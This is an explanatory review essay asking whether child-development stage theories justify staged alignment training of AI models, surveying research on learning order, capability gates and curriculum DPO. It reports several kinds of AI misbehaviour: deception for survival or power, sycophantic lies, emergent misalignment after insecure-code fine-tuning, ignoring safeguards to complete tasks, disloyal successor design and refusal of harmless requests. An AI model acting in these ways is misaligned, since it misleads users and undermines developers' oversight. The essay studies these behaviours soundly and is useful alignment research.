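The same mathematics accounts for some real similarities between networks and children. Children typically distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish one kind of bird from another. A network trained on the features of living things learns these distinctions in the same order, because the broad one predicts more of the features and so is a stronger pattern. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the theory, mentions this among several aspects of children's concept learning that simple linear networks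 reproduce.

A network's learning order can also resemble children's because of the data chosen to train it. In 1989 James McClelland trained a network to predict which side of a balance would go down. Like young children, it first considered only the weights and later took account of their distance from the centre. It learned in this order because McClelland had given it more problems in which weight alone decided the answer, on the assumption that children also have more experience with weight.

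Language models and children learn language in only partly the same order. Linnea Evanson, Yair Lakretz and Jean-Rémi King trained 48 small language models and compared them with 54 children aged from eighteen months to six years. The models acquired grammatical skills in a consistent order, and some of it matched the children's. But the models learned the skills in parallel, with even the last to develop improving from the start. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen found in 2022 that word frequency influenced the order in which models learned words much more than it did for children, and that concreteness affected the two differently.

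The match is closer in mathematics. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shubhra Mishra, Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman, who found that models acquired mathematical skills in an order correlated with the school curriculum, even though the training data were in random order. The correlation could arise because both orders follow prerequisites, such as addition before long multiplication.

The clearest mismatch comes from models that handle images as well as text. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 of these models on twelve abilities grouped by Piaget's stages. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, on five of the abilities.

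| Ability | Stage assigned by Li and colleagues | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Sensorimotor | 88.1% | 52.9% |
| Taking another's perspective | Concrete operational | 92.0% | 43.1% |
| Conservation | Concrete operational | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| Understanding intentions | Formal operational | 82.0% | 85.2% |
| Using tools | Formal operational | 91.9% | 96.9% |

A model that has mastered a late ability but still fails an early one can't have needed the early one first. Across the models, object permanence scores also had little relation to scores on most later abilities, and larger models were slightly worse at taking another's perspective. *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less* (2024) reports, as its title indicates, another case in which models have a later idea but lack an earlier one.

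However, these tests differ from those that infants pass. To test object permanence, Li and colleagues showed models videos in which someone hid a ball under one of several cups and then moved the cups around. A five-month-old who looks longer at an impossible event might also lose track of the ball. A model could lose track of it and fail the test even if it represents hidden objects well, just as small changes to a task alter what children can do. The stage labels are also doubtful, because children understand many intentions and use simple tools long before they are twelve.

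A defender of stages could reply that the models' late abilities don't reflect real understanding. Li and colleagues paired 45 of their questions with altered versions that had the opposite correct answer. Almost no model did equally well on both versions, which suggests that many relied on familiar-looking pictures. Missing the early lessons may cause this. Testing that would require teaching one model about hidden objects first and comparing it with another that had the same lessons in random order.

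### Critical periods

A critical period is a time when experience has effects that later experience can't reverse. For example, if nobody corrects badly blurred vision in one eye in early childhood, the child may never see well with that eye, even with glasses. Critical periods are the best reason to think timing could matter in training, since the same lesson would have different effects at different times.

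Networks that classify images have something like critical periods. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) trained networks on blurred images, then on sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data. If the initial blurring went on long enough, it did lasting harm, even though these networks saw as many sharp images as a network trained only on sharp ones. The networks were most sensitive to blur at around the thirtieth pass, and later blurring had little or no effect. But they recovered fully from early training on upside-down images or scrambled labels.

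*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports a similar result for networks with two inputs, like a pair of eyes. Blurring one input early in training permanently impaired the network, and the impairment was worse in deeper networks. Michael Kleinman and colleagues have since found critical periods even in deep linear networks like the one Saxe and colleagues analysed, so such periods don't require a maturing brain. According to *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), the first passes through the data also determine how well some training techniques work.

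These experiments are a good reason to avoid faulty data at the start of training, but not to begin with easy data. Starting with blurred images harmed these networks, even though blurring simplifies an image and someone reasoning from child development might have recommended it because newborns see poorly.

Human language learning also seems to have a critical period. People who start a second language after childhood usually end up less proficient in it than those who start earlier. Adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language entirely, but children can. Some Korean-born adoptees in France no longer recognised Korean, although they had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

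In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues found no critical period effects in ordinary language models. They trained some models on German or Finnish together with English from the start, and others on German or Finnish before English. The models that started English later generally learned it at least as well. In a similar experiment with English as the first language, models that were no longer trained on English soon forgot almost all of it, while those still trained on it forgot nothing. Extending the initial English training from 6 to 48 passes through the data did not prevent the forgetting.

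To make the models behave more like people, Constantinescu and colleagues had to make them less adaptable when the second language began. They added a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

total error = second-language error + λ Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the first phase, and *F*ᵢ estimates how much the first language depends on it. With a large λ, the model kept its first language but learned little of the second, and with a small λ, the reverse was true. So being learned first wasn't enough to make a lesson last, and the researchers could protect it only by making later learning worse.

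Earlier experiments with much smaller networks suggested that long training makes a network resistant to change. Constantinescu and colleagues think modern models may have enough spare capacity to avoid this. Other recent results also give little support to a critical period for language in networks. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained models on speech addressed to children, and those that started the second language later tended to be better at distinguishing its sounds. In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) found that the penalty barely changed a tiny model's internal representations, but they ran each condition only once and didn't vary when the second language began.

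### Prerequisites, frequency or stages

Networks trained on shuffled text acquire many skills in roughly the same order, but this could happen without stages. A network may learn one skill before another because the first is part of the second, or because the training text contains more examples of the first. The models that Liu and colleagues compared all learned from large collections of mostly English text, so what was common in one model's training text was usually common in the others'.

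An experiment could distinguish these explanations. Suppose that models always learn countries' capitals before their currencies. A researcher could add text about currencies until they came up more often than capitals. If frequency explains the order, the order should reverse, as the equation for the linear network predicts when the weaker pattern becomes the stronger. If knowing the capital were a prerequisite for knowing the currency, no amount of extra text would reverse the order. If both depended on stages, models would learn currencies only after a general change that also showed up in unrelated tasks.

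The smooth decline in a large model's overall error is some evidence against learning through a few large reorganisations that each affect all of the model's skills at once. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that models learn many separate skills, each quite suddenly, in order of how much each reduces the error. Because these small jumps happen at different times, they add up to a smooth curve. This proposal is compatible with a fairly fixed order of skills, but not with a few large reorganisations.

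A trainer doesn't need to impose an order that appears anyway, whatever its cause. Elgaar and Amiri saw the same phases however they arranged the text. These studies also don't show how to arrange lessons about values, because they followed skills such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and none tested whether a model understands punishment before fairness.

Liu and colleagues suggest using the order more modestly, to check whether a model is acquiring abilities ahead of schedule or behind it. If developers knew that one skill usually appears shortly before a dangerous one, they could test more often once they saw the first, without changing the order of the training text.

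## What the evidence on children predicts about staged alignment training

The evidence on children gives little support to the idea that a learner must complete one general stage before starting the next. But some other consistent findings about children suggest how staged alignment training might go wrong. These predictions are only worth testing if we say in advance what results would count against them.

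### Good conduct in one domain

Children who know that a ball of clay rolled into a sausage still contains the same amount of clay may deny for another two years or more that it weighs the same. If networks resemble children in this respect, a model that learns good conduct in one domain will improve by very different amounts in others, even where the same principle applies. For example, it might learn to admit mistakes in its code but still invent sources for a history essay.

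Researchers could test this by training a model to be honest in one domain and measuring how much its honesty improves in others. Suppose training on code raises honesty by 40 percentage points on code, 30 on medicine and 5 on history. The gain on medicine is then 75% of the gain on code, and the gain on history is about 13%. The prediction would be wrong if these percentages were nearly equal across many domains.

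We also shouldn't predict that the same domains will lag in every model, because children vary too much in which abilities they develop first. Gelman and Baillargeon describe a study that followed children over time. Thirteen of them could say whether a bunch of flowers had more roses or more flowers before they understood that an amount stays the same when its appearance changes. Twelve could do so only afterwards, and thirteen passed both tests at the same time.

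Early results on language models are mixed. *Rift* (2026) trained a detector to recognise from a model's internal activity when the model was lying about one subject, and the detector worked perfectly on two others. This result counts against uneven transfer, though the lies all followed the same template. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), similar detectors worked across most kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear.

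A detector's success doesn't show how a model will behave, but there is other evidence that conduct learned on one task can spread to many others. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers on about 20% of unrelated tasks, up from none. The prediction drawn from children would fail if good conduct spread as easily as this, and to about the same degree everywhere.

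### The wording and threshold of a gate

Tests of what seems to be one ability can give very different results. More children passed Piaget's number task when a "naughty" teddy bear, rather than the experimenter, moved the counters. In a study that Gelman and Baillargeon cite, 134 of 408 children (33%) could arrange objects in order, but only 41 (10%) could restore the order after someone had mixed the objects up.

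We should therefore expect that whether a model passes a capability gate will often depend on how the test is worded and where the threshold is set. Any model will fail if the threshold is high enough, so the prediction is only interesting if small changes to the wording or threshold can change the result. The prediction would be wrong if most models got the same result under twenty reasonable wordings and with the threshold a few points higher or lower.

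A model's test result can depend as much on the grader's instructions as on the questions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reworded a grading model's instructions and found that the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A gate that allowed 25% could therefore pass or fail the same model depending on the wording. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that repeating a test with the same prompt shows only that the result is repeatable. Testers also have to vary things like the wording, the order of the answers and the earlier conversation.

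Suppose that a developer tests a model's honesty before training it to act on its own. It is honest 95% of the time about its code, 80% about medicine and 55% when the truth would disappoint the user. The average is

(95 + 80 + 55) / 3 ≈ 77,

so the model passes a gate set at 75. It moves on to the next phase although it misleads users almost half the time when the news is bad.

Averaging the three scores would make sense if honesty were a structured whole, because they would then be rough measurements of one ability and their errors would partly cancel out. If honesty instead develops separately in each domain, the average hides the domain that most needs attention.

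The result could also easily change. If half the questions concerned disappointing news and a quarter concerned each of the other two domains, the average would be 71 and the model would fail. It would also fail if a different wording lowered the worst score from 55 to 49. Even with the same wording and mix of questions, a model with exactly these rates of honesty would fail by chance about one time in five if there were 100 questions per domain.

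The developer could instead require 75% in every domain, much as Winstanley uses the hardest task to decide how far a child belongs to a stage. This would stop the model in the example, but it would also stop many better ones. If there were 20 domains, again with 100 questions each, a model that was honest 80% of the time in every domain would have a more than 80% chance of scoring below 75% in at least one. With 1,000 questions per domain, this would almost never happen.

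### Earlier behaviour after later training

According to Siegler's overlapping waves theory, children keep using their old methods for some time after they learn better ones. *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) fitted a statistical model of this pattern to multiplication, and *Beyond Structure and Change* found that simpler mental operations still played a part after more complex ones emerged. If alignment training follows the same pattern, an AI model's earlier behaviour will remain available afterwards and return when the context favours it. A model that has learned to say it doesn't know might go back to guessing when a question looks like part of a quiz.

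Houdé and Borst (2015), in *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain*, argue that people have to suppress the old method each time. They describe an experiment on adults who tended to choose whichever shapes a logical rule mentioned, even when this was wrong. Some practised resisting the tempting answer on a different problem, while others learned the logic behind that problem. Only the first group stopped making the mistake. This might suggest that explaining a rule to a model won't remove the habit that conflicts with it. But in a related brain-imaging study, the resistance training also included emotional warnings that the logic lessons lacked, so something other than practice may have helped.

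Seeing a model guess again is not enough to confirm the prediction, because a model that never had the habit might also guess under pressure. A better test would compare how many examples it takes to make each model guess regularly. If the model with the old habit needs just as many as the other, the habit has gone and the prediction is wrong.

### Different orders with similar results

Children can learn conservation earlier than Piaget's timetable predicts, and in Lawrence Walker's experiment, moral arguments two stages above a child's own helped about as much as arguments one stage above. We should therefore expect an AI taught the same alignment lessons in many different orders to behave similarly, and the behavior to last equally well, unless one lesson is a prerequisite for another.

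A 1971 experiment by Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso, which Gelman and Baillargeon describe, illustrates the exception. Young children learned which stick was longer in each neighbouring pair of five coloured sticks, without seeing their full lengths. They then compared the second stick with the fourth, a pair they had never studied. They were right at least 78% of the time, and the children who best remembered how each of these two sticks compared with the third did best.

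Nobody can work out that A is longer than C without first learning how each compares with B. But the children did not need to reach a new stage of reasoning to do this, because their main difficulty was remembering the comparisons. Similarly, a model can't judge which of two rules should give way until it knows both.

The prediction would be wrong if one order regularly produced more robust behavior even though none of the lessons was a prerequisite for another. All the models should finish with the same mixed review of the lessons, so that none benefits from having just been trained on the subject of the test. Researchers should also decide beforehand how large a difference matters. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports average scores of 86% when harmlessness training came before helpfulness training, and 82% in the reverse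 order. It calls these scores comparable, but a developer might reasonably care about a difference of four percentage points.

### A recipe on another model

Dasen found that children in different cultures were ahead on different tasks from the same Piagetian stage, depending partly on what their communities needed. By analogy, a staged training recipe tuned on one model or data set should lose much of its advantage on another. A recipe that beat shuffled training by about the same margin on several unrelated models and data sets would count against this prediction.

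Research on children also suggests that a change of data will do more damage to a training recipe than a change of model. Winstanley cites findings that some non-Western children were delayed on Piaget's tasks, but that the delay shrank with more contact with Western culture and disappeared among those who grew up in a Western setting. The delay seems to have come from the children's experience, perhaps including their familiarity with such tests. Since the broad stages came in the same order in most places, the main phases of a recipe may carry over better than details such as the length of each phase.

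### From children to networks

Refuting stage theory removes a reason for staged training, but it isn't evidence that staged training fails. Suppose someone was 40% confident, on engineering grounds, that a staged recipe would work, and learning about Piaget's theory raised this to 60%. If the theory turns out to be wrong, their confidence should return to 40%, not fall below it.

It may still seem inconsistent to reject the argument from children to staged training and then use evidence about children to predict how such training will fail, since both are analogical arguments. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) explains that such arguments use known similarities between two things to support a further similarity, and that the support comes in degrees. According to *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*, the philosopher Paul Bartha thinks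 we should look mainly at how the known similarities are linked to the conclusion. We therefore have to ask what causes each finding in children and whether networks have anything similar.

Children's brains and bodies mature, while a network usually has the same number of weights throughout training. This greatly weakens the argument for a fixed timetable, because maturation was one of the better explanations for why a child might be unable to skip a stage. It hardly affects the predictions about gates or transfer. It also weakens the prediction about earlier behaviour, because Houdé and Borst attribute the suppression of old habits to the maturing prefrontal cortex, and a network might overwrite habits that a person can only suppress.

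Developers also control what a model learns from, whereas parents control only a small part of a child's experience. If honesty transfers poorly from code to medicine, a developer can add medical examples. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, training a detector on all the kinds of truth together largely restored its performance. Uneven transfer may therefore be common after narrow training but fairly easy to repair.

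Researchers can test these predictions directly by restarting training from copies of the same network. This makes analogies with children less necessary, but it makes the predictions no less likely to be true.

The amount of text a language model has read may be its most important difference from a young child. Before alignment training begins, the model has already read about punishment, fairness, law and moral philosophy in no particular order, so staged training cannot introduce it to morality. This seriously weakens the comparison. It also makes uneven transfer less certain, because the model may already have connected domains that a child would have to learn separately.

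These differences weaken the original argument more than they weaken the predictions, mainly because the argument depends on children and networks sharing a constraint on the order of learning. Most of the predictions require only that a learner's performance depend on what it has studied and how it is tested.

### Other explanations for the same results

These five predictions are so modest that they are also easy to explain in other ways. An engineer could make all of them without knowing Piaget's work.

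| Prediction | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|
| Good conduct transfers unevenly | The training examples came from only a few domains |
| Passing a gate depends on wording and threshold | The model has seen some phrasings more than others, and its score is close to the threshold |
| Earlier behaviour remains available | Alignment training is short, and methods such as DPO discourage large departures from the earlier model |
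| Different orders give similar results | The models eventually learn from the same examples |
| A recipe carries over poorly | The developer chose the settings that suited one model and data set |

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) supports the narrow-data explanation. Its detectors of correct answers transferred poorly when trained on one data set. Training them on three data sets improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models tested. The paper gives figures for three of those models, with improvements between 23 and 42 percentage points.

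The developmental account and the narrow-data account both make uneven transfer likely, so observing it would do little to distinguish them. If models still lagged in some domains after equally varied training in all of them, that would be more informative, especially if children lagged in the same domains.

The predictions of the developmental and engineering accounts come closest to conflicting on what happens to earlier lessons. Forgetting implies that later training can erase them, as when Constantinescu and colleagues' bilingual models lost almost all of their first language. The overlapping waves theory implies that an earlier lesson survives even when the model's answers no longer show it. Quick relearning would be consistent with that survival, but it would not establish the developmental account, because an engineer would also expect it if later training had changed the relevant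 weights only slightly.

### Reasons for staging without stages

The strongest case for staged training is that some phases are prerequisites for others, the path a model takes through training can affect the result, and developers can inspect the model between phases. These reasons don't depend on a comparison with children.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the argument from prerequisites for a model that carries out tasks on the web. Supervised fine-tuning comes first because reinforcement learning needs valid attempts to grade. If one attempt in a thousand is valid, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of containing a valid one. If fine-tuning raises the rate to 30%, that chance rises to 94%. DPO comes next, to establish safety and good manners before reinforcement learning starts rewarding completed tasks. Otherwise, the model may learn to ignore a safeguard to complete a few more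 tasks.

The case for fine-tuning first is very strong, but the case for putting safety before reinforcement learning is weaker, because a model can lose what it learned earlier. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, rewarded models only for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A model that had already learned to refuse harmful requests then refused 17 percentage points fewer of them. This is a reason to repeat safety training during or after reinforcement learning.

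The same researchers found good evidence that the order of training affects the result (path-dependence). They gave two copies of a partly trained model the same web text and safety text in opposite orders, then gave both the same fine-tuning and DPO. During DPO, refusal of harmful requests fell by an average of 21 points when the safety text had come last and 36 when it had come first. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found that swapping the order of DPO and reinforcement learning changed how strongly models exaggerated a political or religious slant in their training data.

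These results count against the prediction that different training orders usually lead to similar outcomes. They don't support a childlike order either, because the safety text worked better when it came later. Its benefit also nearly vanished in a model with far more previous training, where the same amount of safety text equaled only about 0.01% of what the model had already read. Models that read the safety text last were also more likely to refuse harmless requests.

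Inspection is useful because a developer who finds a fault after one phase can return to the previous checkpoint without repeating all the training. But Lu and colleagues also show how inspection can fail. After fine-tuning, six versions of their model scored within about one point of one another on following instructions, refusal and general ability, yet their refusal scores fell by very different amounts in the next phase. A developer who tested only their current behaviour would have treated them as interchangeable. It would be safer to test a copy of each model after a short trial of the next phase before deciding whether to continue.

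## Experiments on the order and durability of alignment training

Researchers have only recently begun to vary the order of alignment training while keeping its content the same, and most of the experiments date from 2026. They very rarely go on to train the model on something else to see whether the aligned behaviour lasts, although this is the most direct test of the claim that training in stages makes values more durable.

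### When safety lessons begin

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The safety lessons began at the start of training, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until the lessons began, a model read only text rated as safe.

A language model made the lessons by rewriting harmful web pages. Some versions kept the facts but explained why acting on them would be dangerous. The language model turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages, so that the model being trained learned to predict when the tag would appear.

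The warning tag makes safer text generation possible. Normally, the model picks each word fragment from the ten most likely. In the safety-aware method, it writes several continuations at once, and a program discards those most likely to be followed by the warning tag.

The best time to start the lessons depended on how the model generated text. With the safety-aware method, models that had the lessons from the beginning were safest. With ordinary generation, models that started them after 20% or 60% of the tokens were safest, both straight after pretraining and after instruction training. Straight after pretraining, the model that had read only safe text was the least safe.

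Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is harmless but can weaken earlier safety training. With the safety-aware method, starting at the beginning was still best. For ordinary generation, they give the best start as 20% in the text, 0% or 20% in the chart caption, and 20% to 60% in the abstract, so only 20% appears in all three.

Models that started later also saw less safety text. The model that started at 60% saw it during only 240 billion tokens of training, compared with 600 billion for the model that saw it throughout. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety text did not consistently make a model safer, so timing must matter too. But an intermediate amount might work best, which would produce the same results even if timing made no difference. To test timing separately from amount, researchers could give every model the same amount of safety text,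 each in a different fifth of its training. They would also need several training runs for each start, whereas Sam and colleagues appear to have done only one.

They remark that people, too, usually learn language and arithmetic before learning about wars and tragedies. A 20% start fits this comparison, but the safety-aware results, which came from models trained in the same way, do not.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

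In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated millions of documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. These made up about 1% of the pretraining text for a model with 6.9 billion weights. They then asked the model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own.

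In situations like those in the documents, the model trained with the extra documents chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained without them. In situations the documents did not cover, the figures were 6% and 40%. Both models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, they then chose the bad option 9% and 34% of the time, respectively, so the later alignment training had not erased the difference.

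Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in the last tenth of this training, or in a short extra phase that made up its final 1%. Before fine-tuning, late documents had more effect than documents spread throughout. After fine-tuning and DPO, the model trained on the documents throughout chose the bad option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in the final 1%. Starting early therefore seems to have added little, even though it involved about ten times as many documents.

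Another model was pretrained with extra documents that described AIs behaving badly. It chose the bad option more often than the model with no extra documents after pretraining (51%), but less often after fine-tuning and DPO. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can more easily correct a behaviour the model has already learned to represent clearly. Removing most text about AI from the pretraining data reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%, a much smaller improvement than adding good examples produced. Like Sam and colleagues' results, these findings count against the idea that a model should be sheltered early in training.

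These experiments tested small models on choosing between two written options, with one training run for each mixture of text. Choosing the right option is also much easier than acting well during a long task.

### Easy refusals before hard ones

The best evidence for a safety curriculum comes from Kumar, Smith and Yadav's *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026). They used DPO to train three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, starting from versions whose safety training had been removed. Each example paired a safe response with an unsafe one. To measure difficulty, they had the model answer the request before DPO and compared its answer with both responses. The example was easy if the answer was more like the safe response and hard if it was more like the unsafe one.

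Kumar and colleagues compared five methods, training each model three times with each method. This table gives the average share of harmful responses on three tests that differed from the training data.

| Method | Order of the examples | DPO's baseline model | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Random | Fixed | 23.5% |
| Sorted | Easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% |
| Growing pool | Random draws from a pool that starts with the easiest and adds harder ones | Fixed | 13.9% |
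| Three phases | Easy, medium, hard, with random order in each | Updated after each phase | 19.1% |
| Full method | Three phases, with a growing pool in each | Updated after each phase | 9.9% |

Only the comparison between sorted and ordinary training tests the effect of the order of the examples alone. Sorting reduced harmful responses by about four percentage points. Sorted training did better on every test with every model, although for one model, Qwen3-8B, the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. The full method, which changes more than the order, reduced harmful responses by almost fourteen points.

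The growing pool also changes how often the model sees each example. After a fraction *s* of training, the pool contains the easiest √*s* of the examples. If training draws evenly from the pool, each example in it comes up 1/√*s* times as often as it would in ordinary training. An example of difficulty *d*, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, joins the pool when *s* = *d*². Over the whole of training, it therefore comes up

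∫ d*s*/√*s* (from *d*² to 1) = 2(1 − *d*)

times as often as usual. The model sees the easiest examples twice as often and hardly ever sees the hardest. Some of the improvement may come from this selection and would remain if the same examples came in random order. In the full method, the pool starts again in each phase, so the examples that almost disappear are the hardest within each third.

Updating the baseline model matters for a different reason. If *h* measures how much more strongly the current model prefers the good response than the baseline model does, the push from an example in DPO is proportional to

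1/(1 + e^(β*h*)),

where Kumar and colleagues set β to 0.1. When *h* has grown to 30, this is about 0.05. Making the current model the new baseline returns *h* to zero and the factor to 0.5, so the push is suddenly about ten times stronger. Kumar and colleagues saw the model's preference for safe responses jump at the start of each phase, and took this as a sign that harder examples were teaching it something new. Phases filled with random examples might produce similar jumps.

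None of the five methods put hard examples first or assigned examples to phases at random, so we know that the full method works but not how much of its success depends on going from easy to hard. In single runs with Qwen3 models of three sizes, its advantage over ordinary DPO grew from about 2 points at 1.7 billion weights to 29 at 8 billion. This is encouraging because the benefits of ordering pretraining text have tended to shrink as models grow.

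### One lesson after another, or both at once

Sorting examples within one kind of training is less drastic than finishing one kind before starting another. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares doing supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO) one after the other with doing them together.

An invented example with a single weight *w* shows why training on DPO and fine-tuning together might help. Suppose that the error on DPO is (*w* − 1)² and the error on fine-tuning is *w*². A developer who runs DPO first and then fine-tunes for long enough will end at *w* = 0, where the average error is 0.5. Training on both at once leads to *w* = 0.5, where the average is 0.25. Making either phase longer will not close the gap, because the last phase reduces only the fine-tuning error.

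Fernando and colleagues proved that the same can happen with a simplified language model. For some data sets, training in sequence never approaches the best compromise, however long each phase lasts. If a weighted coin toss decides which kind of training to do at each step, the gap shrinks towards zero. They also ran experiments on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using another model to compare its responses with those in a set of human preference data. The second model rated Llama's responses better 57–66% of the time after training in sequence and 82–88% after joint or alternating training. Scores on a general knowledge test differed by only about three points.

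The gap in preference is large, but the proof shows only that bad cases exist, and it puts DPO before fine-tuning, the reverse of the usual order. The result doesn't help someone who has to fine-tune first because the model cannot yet write a coherent answer. Once a model is ready for both kinds of training, though, the result supports mixing them or returning to earlier material, as Li Auto's team did when it carried logic problems from one phase into the next.

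*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to teach a Llama model four pairs of lessons, each in both orders. The score is the share of response pairs for which training strengthened the model's preference for the better response, so 50% means no overall change. The table gives the scores after both lessons.

| Data set | Lesson | Score if taught first | Score if taught second |
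|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| | Helpfulness | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| | Coherence | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| | Helpfulness | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| | Honesty | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Most lessons scored slightly higher when they came second, but order never changed a score by more than four points. In the two exceptions, harmlessness scored higher when it came first, by margins small enough to be due to chance in a single training run.

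With HH-RLHF, both training orders led to similar final helpfulness. Training for helpfulness first raised it to 66.1%, but it fell to 55.4% during harmlessness training. In the other order, harmlessness training reduced helpfulness to 38.1%, and helpfulness training then raised it to 57.8%. Forgetting therefore looks more serious if we consider only the first order.

With UltraFeedback, by contrast, training on either honesty or instruction following improved the other from the start. Training on honesty alone raised the instruction-following score to 85.8%. Developers would therefore do better to examine how two objectives interact than to look for a general rule about which to train first.

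Bhandari and colleagues found that the two lessons pushed the weights in directions almost at right angles to each other in every case, even where scores fell. The lessons therefore seem to cause forgetting indirectly, not by pushing in opposite directions, though the researchers measured only the small set of added weights that they trained. They also did not train both lessons together, so their results don't show whether mixing would have prevented the losses. Harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF may mean just that one response is less harmful than the other. Kumar and colleagues screened that data set and found that 82% of the preferred responses were unsafe.

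### Training directly for stage 6

None of these lessons came from a theory of moral development. The most direct test of Kohlberg's scheme is in *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (2026), in which Endo trained three families of models to reason at stage 6.

GPT-4o wrote 50 moral dilemmas, and an expert in adult development checked them. Each model answered the dilemmas in its usual way. The training material paired these answers with stage 6 answers, which appealed to universal principles such as justice and human dignity. Supervised fine-tuning taught each model to imitate the stage 6 answers, and DPO then taught it to prefer them to its original ones.

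Two trained reviewers scored the models' answers to 20 new dilemmas. Endo also gave the models 40 prompts that assigned them a character allowed to deceive people in order to survive or gain power. A response counted as deceptive if it went along with the request, and as non-deceptive if it refused or redirected it towards something ethical.

| Model | Average stage before | Average stage after | Deceptive responses before | Deceptive responses after |
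|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Japanese) | 4.7 | 6.0 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o (English) | 4.9 | 6.0 | 45% | 22.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 5.1 | 5.6 | In a chart only | 87.5% |
| Llama3-3B | 5.0 | 5.8 | In a chart only | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 | 5.7 | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 | 5.8 | 40% | 50% |

Every model's stage score rose, but deception fell clearly only in GPT-4o. In Japanese, the fall was very unlikely to be due to chance. In English, the test Endo used for the Japanese figures gives a *p*-value of about 0.06, which is weaker evidence. Endo says the Llama models resisted the training and the Qwen models learned to use ethical language to justify deception. The rise in Qwen3-32B was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.22) and may be noise.

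Endo's example of Qwen misusing ethics is also weak. When asked for a plan to gain as much power as possible, Qwen proposed building on universal ethical principles and promoting ethical AI in collaboration with people. This answer could be cynical, but it could also be the kind of ethical redirection that Endo's rules count as non-deceptive. Two reviewers made these judgements, and Endo did not measure how often they agreed.

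The model families differed in both design and how Endo trained them. OpenAI's service fine-tuned GPT-4o, probably by adjusting all its weights, while the Llama and Qwen models were fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights. Endo thinks this explains most of the difference between the families, which is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effects of training method and model design. The interpretation has also changed. *Vertical Moral Growth*, an abstract from 2025, attributed the result in Llama3-70B to "catastrophic forgetting", which would mean that the training had destroyed something useful, whereas the newer interpretation, resistance, would mean that it had changed too little.

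This is a strange way to apply Kohlberg's theory. The theory says that people go through the stages in order and cannot skip any, yet Endo trained every model directly for stage 6, a stage at which Kohlberg himself had stopped scoring anyone. If the theory applied to language models, this training should not have worked. The models might have skipped the earlier stages, or their scores might not measure a stage in Kohlberg's sense.

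Testing whether the order matters would require training one model on answers at stage 4, then 5, then 6, and another on the same answers in random order. Training a third model on 50 ordinary refusals to deceive could show whether Kohlberg's theory adds anything. Endo ran none of these comparisons, so even GPT-4o's improvement may have nothing to do with moral stages.

The paper cites Romero and Moore for the claim that a machine's moral thinking should follow human development. Its bibliography marks this source as a "plausible entry constructed based on the user's text", which seems to be a note left by an AI writing tool. Another entry by Romero and Moore has the catalogue number of an unrelated paper in the bibliography. Endo acknowledges using AI to help with the literature review. These bibliography problems don't affect the measurements, but they make the citation unreliable as support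 for the claim.

### What a stage score measures

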